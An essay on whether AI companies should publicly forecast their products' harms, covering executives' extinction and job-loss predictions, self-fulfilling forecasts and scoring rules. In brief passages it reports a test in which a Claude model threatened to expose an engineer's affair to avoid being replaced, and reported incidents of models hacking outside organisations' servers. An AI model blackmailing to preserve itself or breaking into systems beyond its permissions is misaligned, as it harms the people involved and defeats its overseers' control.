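# Should AI developers publicly forecast the harms of their own products?

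## What have AI developers predicted about their own products?

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google DeepMind, Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Since 2023, the heads of several of these companies have warned publicly that the kind of AI they continue to build may put large numbers of people out of work, and that it may escape human control or kill many people, perhaps everyone. People disagree about whether they should issue such warnings, partly because the speakers stand to gain or lose a great deal from how the public sees AI, and partly because a prediction from a technology's maker may change how others respond to it.

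A developer here is a company that makes AI models. A harm forecast is a public statement by a developer or its leaders that its products, or AI of the same kind, will or may cause a particular harm. Catastrophe forecasts are about mass death, loss of human control over AI, or extinction. Displacement forecasts are about people losing work to AI. Jim Farley, the head of Ford, said in 2025 that AI "is going to replace literally half" of white-collar workers, according to Axios' *Jobs crisis in plain sight* (2025). His prediction is as stark as any developer's forecast about jobs, but it differs from theirs because he has no AI model to advertise or hold back.

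### Forecasts and their neighbours

Developers publish other things about danger, and news coverage tends to run them together with forecasts.

Some of the developers' statements about harm describe events that have already happened. According to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC7, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. Investigators can check claims like these against server logs, but they can't check a forecast until its date arrives, if it has one.

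Others are test results for a single model. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, it reported that in one test the model read emails suggesting that it would soon go offline and that the engineer in charge of replacing it was having an affair, then threatened to expose the affair. The test covered one model in a situation its testers invented, so a forecast based on it needs a further argument, which a reader can doubt while accepting the result. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the source of most of the forecasts below, offers such an argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Some critics say that such tests entrap the model, and he replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers would recognise only afterwards.

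Policy demands are also distinct from predictions. In the interview behind Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei suggested a "token tax" that would send perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model to the government for redistribution. Someone could share his fears about jobs without supporting the tax, or vice versa.

How easily a forecast can be proved wrong depends on its form. Farley made a flat prediction, which will be wrong if white-collar employment holds up. A probability is harder to test with one outcome, because a 25% chance of disaster is compatible with disaster and with its absence. ABC7 carried a conditional forecast that Amodei made on 12 September 2026: within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) could be capable of seizing control of the internet, unless companies put more time into safeguards. If companies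 do so and the internet survives, the forecast is neither confirmed nor refuted, and Amodei can fairly claim that this outcome was the purpose of the forecast. Scenarios are even harder to hold anyone to, because they can be useful without being likely. In the January essay, Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, and to think about what a national security adviser should fear.

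How much of a prediction's original wording reaches the public depends on where the developer makes it. In an interview, the reporter picks which words to quote and paraphrases the rest. People who read an essay see its author's caveats. Developers also publish reports on their models and how they are misused, usually in drier language. For example, in September 2026 Anthropic wrote that the risks of its models "will increase, unless AI developers and society's defenders act to make them safer". A company that sells shares to the American public, as Anthropic was preparing to do that autumn, must also file a securities document listing its risk factors, the things that could harm the company or its shareholders.

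### Catastrophe

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. IT Brew (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The list also includes two co-founders of xAI and Mustafa Suleyman, who then headed Inflection AI and now heads Microsoft's AI division.

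The sentence is a policy demand that contains a forecast that there is a risk of extinction, large enough to rank with the other risks it names. It gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, so someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign in good conscience. The omissions were deliberate, or at least convenient. The Center's stated aims were to make severe risks easier to talk about and to let experts see how many of their colleagues took them seriously, and fewer people would have signed a more exact sentence.

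Among individual AI leaders, Altman has called superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Musk has called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) quotes both remarks in support of an international halt.

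AI researchers use "p(doom)" for a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster. Among the heads of AI developers, Amodei is the one whose estimate journalists quote most, and he has given at least three versions of it. In July 2023 he told a conference audience that he expected things to go really well but saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong", as Oreskovic's *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (2023) reported. He also advised against freaking out about the long-term danger. By that October he was giving a 10 to 25% chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human ...". Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) quoted this as a recent remark on 17 October. It probably comes from an interview released eleven days earlier, The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI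 Predictions Through 2030* (2023), which has a chapter on the probability of AI catastrophe. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) on stage in September 2025, Amodei said that he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

These are estimates of three differently worded events, not one estimate that rose over time. None of the events is extinction, and none has a time limit. A permanent dictatorship that ruled by means of AI, which Amodei also fears, would fit all three descriptions without killing everyone. The 2025 figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for an outcome in between and suggests that he was speaking loosely. Press reports conveyed little of this. Axios explained p(doom) in the same article as the chance that AI "destroys humanity", and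 TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described the remark as a 25% chance of "society-ending disaster".

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote. He was supporting Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that inside a laboratory a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas the public hears it as it would a 10% chance of an aeroplane crashing. Hubinger gave the number as his own view, which may not count as the company's,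 but most of the coverage treated it as if it did.

Leaders of other AI developers have been vaguer. Musk has put his figure as high as 20%. Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that he was optimistic but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high".

### Jobs

The best-known displacement forecast comes from Axios's interview with Amodei, published on 28 May 2025. Axios paraphrased him as saying that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to between 10 and 20% in the next one to five years. The closest direct quotation describes what Axios presented as one very possible scenario, in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year, the budget is balanced "and 20% of people don't have jobs". Amodei was therefore describing unemployment during a boom, with plenty of wealth to redistribute, which is why the interview also covers taxes.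 The phrase "white-collar bloodbath", which has been associated with him ever since, comes from Axios's headline and appears in none of the article's quotations from him.

Anthropic's CEO told Axios that developers have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming" and that most of the people affected had no idea. On the same day, Morris (2025), in *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs*, kept the "could" but changed the period from one to five years to "within five years". The change is small, but it removes the doubt about timing that the range conveyed.

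Suleyman's forecast is nearer-term. According to a May 2026 Fortune headline, he expected AI to automate all white-collar work within 18 months. A headline is poor evidence of what a person said, and automating work does not necessarily abolish jobs, since a firm may give its staff other work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta predicted in January 2025 that his company would "probably in 2025" have an AI that could serve as a mid-level software engineer, and that the need for human programmers would eventually shrink. The first prediction is a capability forecast of the kind companies routinely make to investors. Only the second is a forecast of harm, and he did not present it as a warning.

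Altman has been more optimistic about work than about extinction. In his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", he argued from the history of technology that a lamplighter who could see today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable, though the lamplighter's own job has disappeared.

### The essay of January 2026

Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology", published on 26 January 2026, runs to about 20,000 words and is the fullest harm forecast that the head of a developer has written. It concerns what he calls powerful AI, meaning a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He worries that such AI might act against people of its own accord, that individuals might use it to kill on a large scale, that a state or company might use it to seize power, that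 it might disrupt the economy, and that rapid change might do damage nobody has foreseen.

He hedges strongly early in the essay, writing, "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood." He calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. He rejects the argument from first principles that AI must end up seeking power over humans, and thinks the odds are good with decisive action. He qualifies even the grimmest passage, on biological weapons. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column on the essay reproduced his view that over a few years there is "a serious risk of a major attack", with deaths possibly in the millions, along with his bet that attacks would not follow as soon as they became widely possible.

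He restated the 2025 jobs forecast, writing that AI "could displace" half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. He complained that some readers had missed the time range and thought he meant that AI was already displacing people, "which I agree it is likely not". He argued that when machines took over farm work, farmers could move to factories because a threshing machine could only thresh. AI, he said, is acquiring general mental skills, so it should also be good at whatever new jobs appear, and it is improving faster than people can retrain. He granted that the labour market might adapt as it did before, but "would bet pretty strongly against it".

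In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) described the prediction in the headlines as one that half of entry-level white-collar jobs "will be eliminated". Kahn also reported Amodei as writing that AI as capable as all humans will arrive within two years. Amodei wrote that it could be "as little as 1–2 years away" but could also be "considerably further out". Some of Amodei's own wording is unqualified, however. In a footnote to the essay, he writes that AI "will disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs, without "could", and elsewhere he writes that in the end "AI will be able to do everything". He says he wants to "jolt people awake", so it is not surprising if readers remember the more alarming versions of his predictions.

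*Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that by May 2026 Amodei was already less pessimistic about jobs. That July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. The two men disagreed less sharply than Fortune (2026) suggested, since McCrory was describing the present and Amodei had agreed in January that AI had probably not yet begun to displace workers.

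### Dissent, and what is in dispute

Not everyone in the industry gives such warnings. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta in 2023 and has since founded his own company, did not sign the extinction statement. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports his opinion that any figure for p(doom) is a wild guess and that AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which sells developers most of their chips, has quarrelled with Amodei over Amodei's motives. Fortune (2025) linked Huang to the charge that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the industry. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie". Other companies have mostly stayed out of the debate. CIO Dive, for example, found no signatory from Amazon in 2023.

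The debate over whether developers should make these forecasts is partly about their effects and partly about the developers' sincerity. Amodei told Axios that workers are already slightly better off if the warning gets through to them. But two days after his interview appeared, Axios' *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people* (2025) reported that chief executives were also listening to AI leaders' predictions, and that those who cut staff because of them might regret it. On sincerity, many people took Hubinger's post for "fear marketing" ahead of a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Kahn judged the January essay to be as much a marketing message as a prophecy, but added that this did not make Amodei insincere.

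The accuracy of these forecasts is hard to assess because the jobs forecast runs until May 2030 and most of the catastrophe forecasts have no deadline. But evidence is already emerging on whether a company that puts the chance of disaster at one in four behaves differently from one that says nothing. Amodei compares AI development to a train that nobody can stop, and says the most anyone can do is steer it "10 degrees in a different direction from where it was going".

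## How can a forecast change what it forecasts?

Amodei says he wants to jolt people awake, which makes sense only if he expects his forecasts to change what happens. A forecast is reflexive if publishing it changes the chance of the event it predicts. A reflexive forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the event more likely, and self-defeating if publishing it makes the event less likely. Sociologists and economists debated such forecasts long before any company trained an AI model. They found that nobody can tell how a forecast affected events just by checking whether it came true.

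### Bank runs and suicidal prophecies

The phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948), he imagines a solvent and flourishing bank in 1932. One Wednesday a rumour goes round that it is about to fail, and depositors queue to withdraw their savings. No bank holds enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the longer the queue grows, the more sense it makes to join it. By the end of Thursday the rumour is true. Merton contrasts this with astronomy, where predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit.

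Merton's definition is narrower than the one above. It covers only a belief that is false at first and leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. He wrote that the result is a "reign of error", because the prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right from the start.

Merton's real subject was racism. White trade unionists barred Black workers, saying that Black workers broke strikes. After the First World War, thousands of unemployed Black workers who were shut out of the unions did take jobs at firms whose staff were on strike, and the unionists felt vindicated. To show that the exclusion had caused the strikebreaking, and not the reverse, Merton pointed to industries where unions had since admitted Black members and Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared. He needed this comparison with places where people had stopped acting on the belief,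 because events in the segregated unions could not settle the question alone.

A prophecy can also prevent what it predicts. Merton mentions such "suicidal" prophecies only in a footnote, which cites his 1936 paper on the unanticipated consequences of purposive action. The paper's example is Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would become more concentrated and workers more miserable. Socialists spread the prediction, workers organised partly in response, and collective bargaining slowed the process Marx had described.

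A forecast can fulfil or defeat itself, depending on whether its listeners gain by doing what others do. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect everyone else to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers who avoid a road because they expect a jam there are hermits. Forecasts tend to fulfil themselves among trackers and defeat themselves among hermits. A single forecast about AI can reach both groups. A law firm that hears its rivals will automate junior work may hurry to do the same, while a student who hears this may choose another career and so never hold a job that AI could take.

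### Can a public forecast still be right?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them false, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025). A forecaster could correct the figure for the public's reaction, but the corrected figure would provoke a different reaction, which would seem to require another correction, and so on. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls that same year, showed that these corrections can end in a forecast that stays accurate after it is published.

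In Palacio-Vera's account of their reasoning, suppliers of a commodity use a forecast of its price to decide how much to sell, so the price depends partly on the forecast. A public forecast is correct if it equals the price after the suppliers have reacted to it. At least one correct forecast exists if the price stays within limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

The proof uses a theorem from topology, but for a single probability a sketch is enough. On a square graph with both axes running from 0 to 100%, the horizontal axis shows the announced chance of an event, and the vertical axis shows the chance that results from the announcement. The two are equal along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The curve of resulting chances starts on the left edge, which is on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, which is on or below it. If the curve has no gaps,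 it must meet the diagonal.

If people's response to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a government will strengthen its flood defences only if its adviser puts the chance of a flood at 10% or more, and that the work would cut the chance from 20% to 5%. If the adviser forecasts less than 10%, the government does nothing and the chance stays at 20%. If the adviser forecasts 10% or more, the government does the work and the chance falls to 5%, so any forecast the adviser announces will be wrong.

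Even where a correct forecast exists, finding it requires knowing how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecaster. Palacio-Vera thinks this requirement is stringent and that public forecasters may never meet it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in some otherwise well-behaved economies, no statistically correct public prediction exists unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

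Perdomo is more optimistic. He proved in a 2025 paper that an algorithm can efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes on average, even when a small change in the forecast causes a sudden change in people's behavior. The algorithm chooses each forecast partly at random and learns from the results of many rounds. A hospital that predicts heart disease in thousands of patients could use such a method, but it would not work for forecasting the chance of human extinction, because there would be no repeated outcomes to learn from.

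### A warning and an alarm that look the same

A small example shows how little a forecaster's track record can reveal. Let p be the announced chance of some disaster and h the true chance once people have heard the announcement, and suppose that

h = a + b·p

Here a is the chance of disaster if nobody says anything, which treats silence as announcing a chance of zero. The number b measures how strongly people react to an announcement and in which direction. A higher announced chance leads people to make the disaster less likely if b is negative and more likely if b is positive, as in a bank run.

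In the first example, people heed the warning, with a = 0.30 and b = −0.5. If a forecaster correctly calculates that the chance is 30% and announces it, the chance falls to 15%. Only an announcement of 20%, the solution of p = 0.30 − 0.5p, matches the chance that results from it.

Now suppose the announcement increases the danger, with a = 0.10 and b = +0.5. The announcement that matches the resulting risk solves p = 0.10 + 0.5p, so it is again 20%.

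| Announced chance | Resulting chance if people heed the warning | Resulting chance if alarm feeds the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing announced | 30% | 10% |
| 10% | 25% | 15% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 15% | 25% |
| 60% | 0% | 40% |

Suppose forecasters announce a 20% chance of disaster a hundred times in each kind of situation. About twenty disasters follow in both, so both sets of forecasts look perfect. But the forecasts prevented about ten disasters in the first kind of situation and caused about ten in the second. An auditor who had only the forecasts and the outcomes could not tell the two apart. The auditor would also need to know a, the chance of disaster if nobody had made a forecast, which nobody can observe once someone has made one. Perdomo makes the same point about his algorithm, whose forecasts can shape events while looking to an observer like nothing more than excellent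 foresight.

A warning that people heed, however, looks like a mistake. In the first situation, forecasters who announce a 30% risk will see disaster strike only 15% of the time, and critics will say they exaggerated the danger twofold. But the risk was 30% before the forecasters announced it, and their announcement halved it. If they had announced 20%, their forecast would have matched the outcome, but disaster would have struck 20% of the time instead of 15%.

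Forecasters still can't claim credit just because nothing happened. If the chance was 15% all along and nobody paid any attention (a = 0.15, b = 0), an announcement of 30% produces the same record, and in this case the critics are right. The claim that "the disaster did not happen because we warned you" is therefore very weak without independent evidence that people acted on the warning.

The example also shows why an honest person might be tempted to exaggerate. In the first situation, announcing 60% eliminates the danger, although a real public's response would not stay linear that far. Listeners who catch a forecaster inflating the numbers will also react less next time, which moves b towards zero. But whenever b is negative, the most accurate announcement is not the most useful one.

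### What accuracy scores reward

Machine learning researchers took up the problem because prediction systems increasingly guide decisions about the people whose behaviour they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts that a borrower may default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper distinguishes two goals for a forecaster. A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would better fit the outcomes that follow from publishing it. It is performatively optimal if it fits those outcomes at least as well as any other forecast would fit the outcomes of being published instead.

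Let θ be the forecast, D(θ) the distribution of outcomes Z that results from publishing it, and ℓ(Z; θ) the penalty for error. The optimal forecast minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over D(θ), a distribution that changes with θ. A forecast θₛ is stable if it minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) over D(θₛ), with that distribution held fixed as θ varies.

With a strictly proper penalty (one that rewards honesty when forecasts have no influence), the stable forecast in the example above is the matching one, 20%. A forecaster can reach it by repeatedly revising the last announcement to match what happened. In the first situation, the announcements would run 30%, 15%, 22.5%, 18.75% and so on, approaching 20%. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that stable forecasts are easier to find than optimal ones because the main methods amount to retraining on the latest data. But *Outside the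 Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case where the only stable forecast is also the worst possible one, if the judge compares each forecast with the outcomes that forecast would have caused.

So what would forecasters do if someone ranked or paid them for accuracy? The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, the squared gap between the announced chance and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The average score is

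h(1 − h) + (p − h)²

The first part reflects how unpredictable the event is, and the second reflects how far the announced forecast is from h. Weather forecasters can reduce only the second part, by announcing h. But forecasters whose words affect h can also reduce the first part, by making the event more predictable.

When people heed the warning, a forecast of 20% matches the resulting chance of disaster and has an average score of 0.160. Announcing 27.5% lowers the true chance to 16.25%. The forecast is then off by more than eleven percentage points, which adds about 0.013 to the score, but the event is also more predictable, so the total falls to 0.149, the best score available. When alarm increases the danger, the average score is 0.10 + 0.3p, where p is the announced probability, so the forecaster does best by announcing zero. That forecast scores better for accuracy than the one that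 would have matched its own result, even though it denies a real 10% chance of disaster.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule, the best-scoring forecast sometimes fails to match the probabilities that result from publishing it. Under fairly mild assumptions, it almost never matches them. In their simulations, some of which use straight-line reactions like those above, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. For events with two outcomes, they found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a matching one. But these rules make the stakes very uneven, so an expert might stand to gain millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee an arbitrarily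 close match.

In both of my numerical examples (the heeded warning and the harmful alarm), the Brier score happens to favour an announcement that leaves people safer than the forecast that matches its own result would. Disaster was already unlikely in both, so making it even less likely was the easiest way to make it more predictable. The score does not favour the safer outcome in an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, where a newspaper forecasts the probability of a bank run and its readers react. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting probability. The Brier score rates 10% and 90% equally, so a forecaster choosing between those two on accuracy alone would have no reason to prefer 10%, where the bank probably survives.

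### "If nothing changes"

A conditional forecast avoids part of the difficulty. In the first situation, the forecaster could say, "If nobody acts on this, the chance of disaster is 30%." People's response can't make that false, because it describes what happens if they don't respond. If they act and the chance drops to 15%, nobody can fairly call the forecast an exaggeration. Amodei's forecast about AI agents seizing the internet has this form.

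Such a forecast can't be tested once people take the advice, and its condition may also be too vague to check. Something always changes, so unless the forecaster has specified which safeguards would count and how much of them would be needed, people can disagree afterwards about whether the condition was met.

Using conditional forecasts to choose between plans creates a subtler problem. Suppose an expert thinks that plan A has a 40% chance of failing and plan B a 95% chance. If a government adopts A, an honest expert will have a poor Brier score, because the outcome is hard to predict. If it adopts B, the expert can forecast failure at 95% and score well. So an expert who cares only about the score should claim that A has a 99% chance of failing. The government will then choose B, and nobody will be able to test the false forecast about A.

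Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that ordinary accuracy scores cannot in general prevent this. One remedy is for the decision-maker to choose at random, giving every plan some chance, but nobody would recommend that for plans that might end in catastrophe. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) offers another, in which several forecasters compete for a fixed total reward. A developer that warns about its own products is in some ways in the expert's position, because listeners may use its forecasts to choose between policies, and most of the policies they reject will never be tried.

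### Are predictions commands?

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Prophecy* (2026) that public predictions about people are mostly attempts to exercise power, and only look like attempts to know something. Her view conflicts with the assumption in the mathematics so far that a forecast is a sincere estimate with side effects.

Véliz's argument starts from the claim that there are no facts about the future. The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026) quotes her as saying that a statement about the future can be "an estimate, a desire, a warning" but "never a fact". She then borrows from J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people use words to do things as well as to describe the world. An official who pronounces a couple married is marrying them, not reporting that they are married. Predictions are phrased like descriptions, but Véliz maintains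 in The Economist (2026) that they are "closer to commands than descriptions". Even "it will rain tomorrow" means "take your umbrella", she said in the Lawfare podcast episode *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026).

Unlike a prediction about rain, a prediction about people changes what they expect and therefore what they do. When a technology executive announces that everybody will soon use AI for everything, Véliz hears an instruction to buy it. People who believe the executive and buy AI make the prediction true. In *Prophecy*, an Oxford podcast, she advises treating predictions as "invitations for defiance" (Véliz and Green, 2026).

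Her best example is close to Merton's. Many employers screen job applicants with similar algorithms, trained on similar data. If one algorithm rates a person unemployable, the others probably will too, and the person finds no work. The prediction comes true because employers act on it, and the vendor can then advertise the algorithm's accuracy.

The first premise is the weakest. Martin Cohen, who reviewed the book for The Philosopher, objects that two plus two will still equal four tomorrow. Véliz could drop the premise without much loss, though, because a statement can be true and still work as a command. Her more important claim is that predictions about people tend to be self-fulfilling, which the University of Oxford's *From Ancient Oracles to AI* lists among the book's main theses. One of her own stories counts against it. Before his 1971 fight with Joe Frazier, Muhammad Ali predicted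 that it would be "no contest". Véliz writes in *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common* that Ali was trying to intimidate Frazier, who fought harder than ever and won.

Warnings are a harder test for Véliz's view, because people who issue them usually say they hope to be wrong. The umbrella example suggests that a warning commands people to protect themselves. A person who obeys "AI may kill us all" tries to prevent that, and so tries to make the prediction false. A sincere warner would want people to follow Véliz's advice to defy predictions. Her idea that predictions are commands still fits warnings, if anything better than it fits other forecasts, but the command is not always to bring about the predicted future.

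Forecasters who want to be wrong can still have a personal stake in what they predict. Véliz tells a story about Louis XI of France, who planned to have his astrologer thrown from a window but first asked him how long he had to live. "I will die three days before Your Majesty," the astrologer replied, and the king never gave the signal to throw him. The king heeded the forecast as a warning, and the astrologer hoped not to die soon, but he also made the forecast to save his own life.

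Véliz is suspicious of catastrophe forecasts for a similar reason. She told Green that people use existential threat as a trump card to justify dangerous policies, such as total surveillance, and that talk of this threat makes AI look much more powerful than it is. She also said that AI much smarter than people is very far away, but that is itself a forecast, and on her own theory it is a veiled command to worry about something else. She can't reject the developers' forecasts just for being forecasts while relying on one of her own. She has to argue that theirs are wrong or that the speakers have bad motives, and either argument needs evidence about the particular forecast.

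Véliz's practical rules are milder than her theory. She objects most to predictions about individuals, because employers and lenders can use them to deny a person a job or a loan. She accepts predictions about populations where they help with public health or supply chains. A forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs may disappear is about a population. It might help a government prepare, and she recommends preparation.

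A warner also cannot control who hears the warning. A legislator may take a catastrophe forecast as a reason for safeguards, while a rival company may conclude that the technology is powerful and that it should hurry. In the earlier example, b is the sum of many such reactions. If safeguards contribute −0.5 and haste contributes +0.3, then b = −0.2 and the warning still helps. If haste contributes +0.6, the warning does harm. The speaker's sincerity does not change the sum. This part of Véliz's case applies most directly to developers. The review quotes her as saying that even sincere predictions "can create currents of political influence that change the world".

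Her suspicion seems most justified when a warning rests on a second forecast that isn't a warning. Amodei says that AI may be disastrous and that nobody can stop its development. People who believe the first claim have a reason to prevent the disaster, but if they also believe the second, they have a reason not to try. If enough legislators believe that nobody can stop AI development, it will go on, and that claim will seem to have been correct.

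## Do forecasts of job loss help to cause job loss?

When Amodei forecast in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, he said he wanted to reach the workers at risk, but their employers heard him too. An employer who expects AI to do a junior analyst's work next year may decide not to hire the analyst now, and the job is then lost even if the AI turns out not to be good enough. Investors could push employers the same way by bidding up the shares of companies that cut staff. Students could avoid the threatened professions, and anxious households could spend less, which would eliminate jobs in shops and restaurants.

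An employer who lays people off after a forecast of job loss may have done so for other reasons, such as having seen AI do the work or needing to save money. To attribute the layoffs to the forecast, a study has to show that people who heard it acted differently from similar people who didn't, and that this eliminated jobs that AI would not have eliminated by then. Few studies come close to showing this.

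### Employers who cut in advance

The closest evidence is *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025), an experiment on German tax advisers. It surveyed 1,736 tax firms and asked what share of the core tasks in four occupations a computer could already do. It then showed a random three-quarters of the firms a government research institute's estimates for some or all of those occupations. These estimates were much higher than most firms' guesses. For tax clerks, for example, the institute's estimate was 100%, and over 99% of firms had guessed lower.

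Employers who saw all four estimates raised their own by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the occupation. Their hiring and firing plans for the next three years and the number of vacancies they advertised did not detectably change. The researchers checked the vacancy numbers against records from Germany's largest vacancy aggregator. The firms did expect more revenue and profit, apparently because each clerk would be able to serve more clients.

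So telling employers that software can do a job doesn't automatically make them cut it. The experiment is weaker evidence about forecasts like Amodei's, because its estimates described what software could already do, not how many people would lose their jobs. Half the firms had nine employees or fewer, and in 2023 Germany had more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk, so an employer who dismissed a clerk would have struggled to replace them. A large bank with plenty of applicants for each junior post might react differently. Even among the tax firms, those already using AI regularly planned to hire less after seeing the estimates. They also planned fewer dismissals, so this looks like a mild hiring freeze that spared existing staff.

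Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, seems a clearer case of a company cutting jobs because of a forecast. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that he would lay off more than 4,000 of its 10,000-plus employees (Fortune, 2026). He wrote that he could have "cut gradually over months or years as this shift plays out" but had chosen to act at once (Axios, *Dorsey's radical workforce reset may embolden CEOs*, 2026). The company described the cuts as a bet on how AI would change productivity (Bloomberg, *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet*, 2026).

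Block's finance chief gave a different impression, telling Fortune (2026) that staff using AI tools had built a risk model in a fraction of the three months it used to take, and that this gave managers confidence in smaller teams. Bloomberg added that Block had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged. The layoffs may therefore have been due partly to a forecast, partly to technology that already worked and partly to ordinary cost-cutting, and nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed. Dorsey also based his forecast partly on tools his company had built, so he might have made it even if no AI developer had warned about jobs.

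Surveys suggest that other chief executives are also acting before they know the results. *The CEO Agenda 2026* (Oliver Wyman Forum, 2026) reports that the share who were reducing junior roles doubled in a year, although 53% thought it was too early to judge the return on their AI spending and 67% were still mainly planning or piloting AI. However, the executives who were cutting junior roles may not be the ones who were unsure about the return.

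In other surveys, only a minority of chief executives expected AI to reduce staff or hiring. A KPMG survey found that only 9% of the heads of large American companies planned to reduce their workforce in 2026 because of AI, while 55% expected AI to make them hire more, according to Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026). The consultancy EY (2026) reported that 20% of chief executives expected AI to reduce hiring, down from 46% in 2024. EY surveyed 1,200 executives in 21 countries, according to Brightmine's *Fewer CEOs believe AI will reduce hiring*.

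The fall from 46% to 20% is some evidence against the view that developers' forecasts drive employers' plans, because the most famous of those forecasts came between the two polls. But the 20% may understate how many executives expected AI to reduce jobs. EY's *Can disciplined ambition unlock growth in a volatile global economy?* (2026) reports that the poll asked how AI would change the company's workforce strategy over three years and allowed up to two answers. One option was "Reducing hiring in certain roles", so an executive who expected to retrain staff, redesign jobs and hire fewer people had to leave one of these out. That option also covers only hiring, so the 20% doesn't show how many executives expected to lay people off. Chief executives also have an obvious reason to sound reassuring about jobs when a pollster asks.

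Job advertisements and layoffs show what employers do, which may differ from what they tell pollsters. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) compared American occupations that are more and less exposed to AI. They found no statistically significant change in advertisements or layoffs in the more exposed occupations as AI spread. Their comparison would capture both what employers did because AI worked and what they did because they expected it to work. If the combined effect is close to zero, forecasts can't have caused many job losses in those occupations so far.

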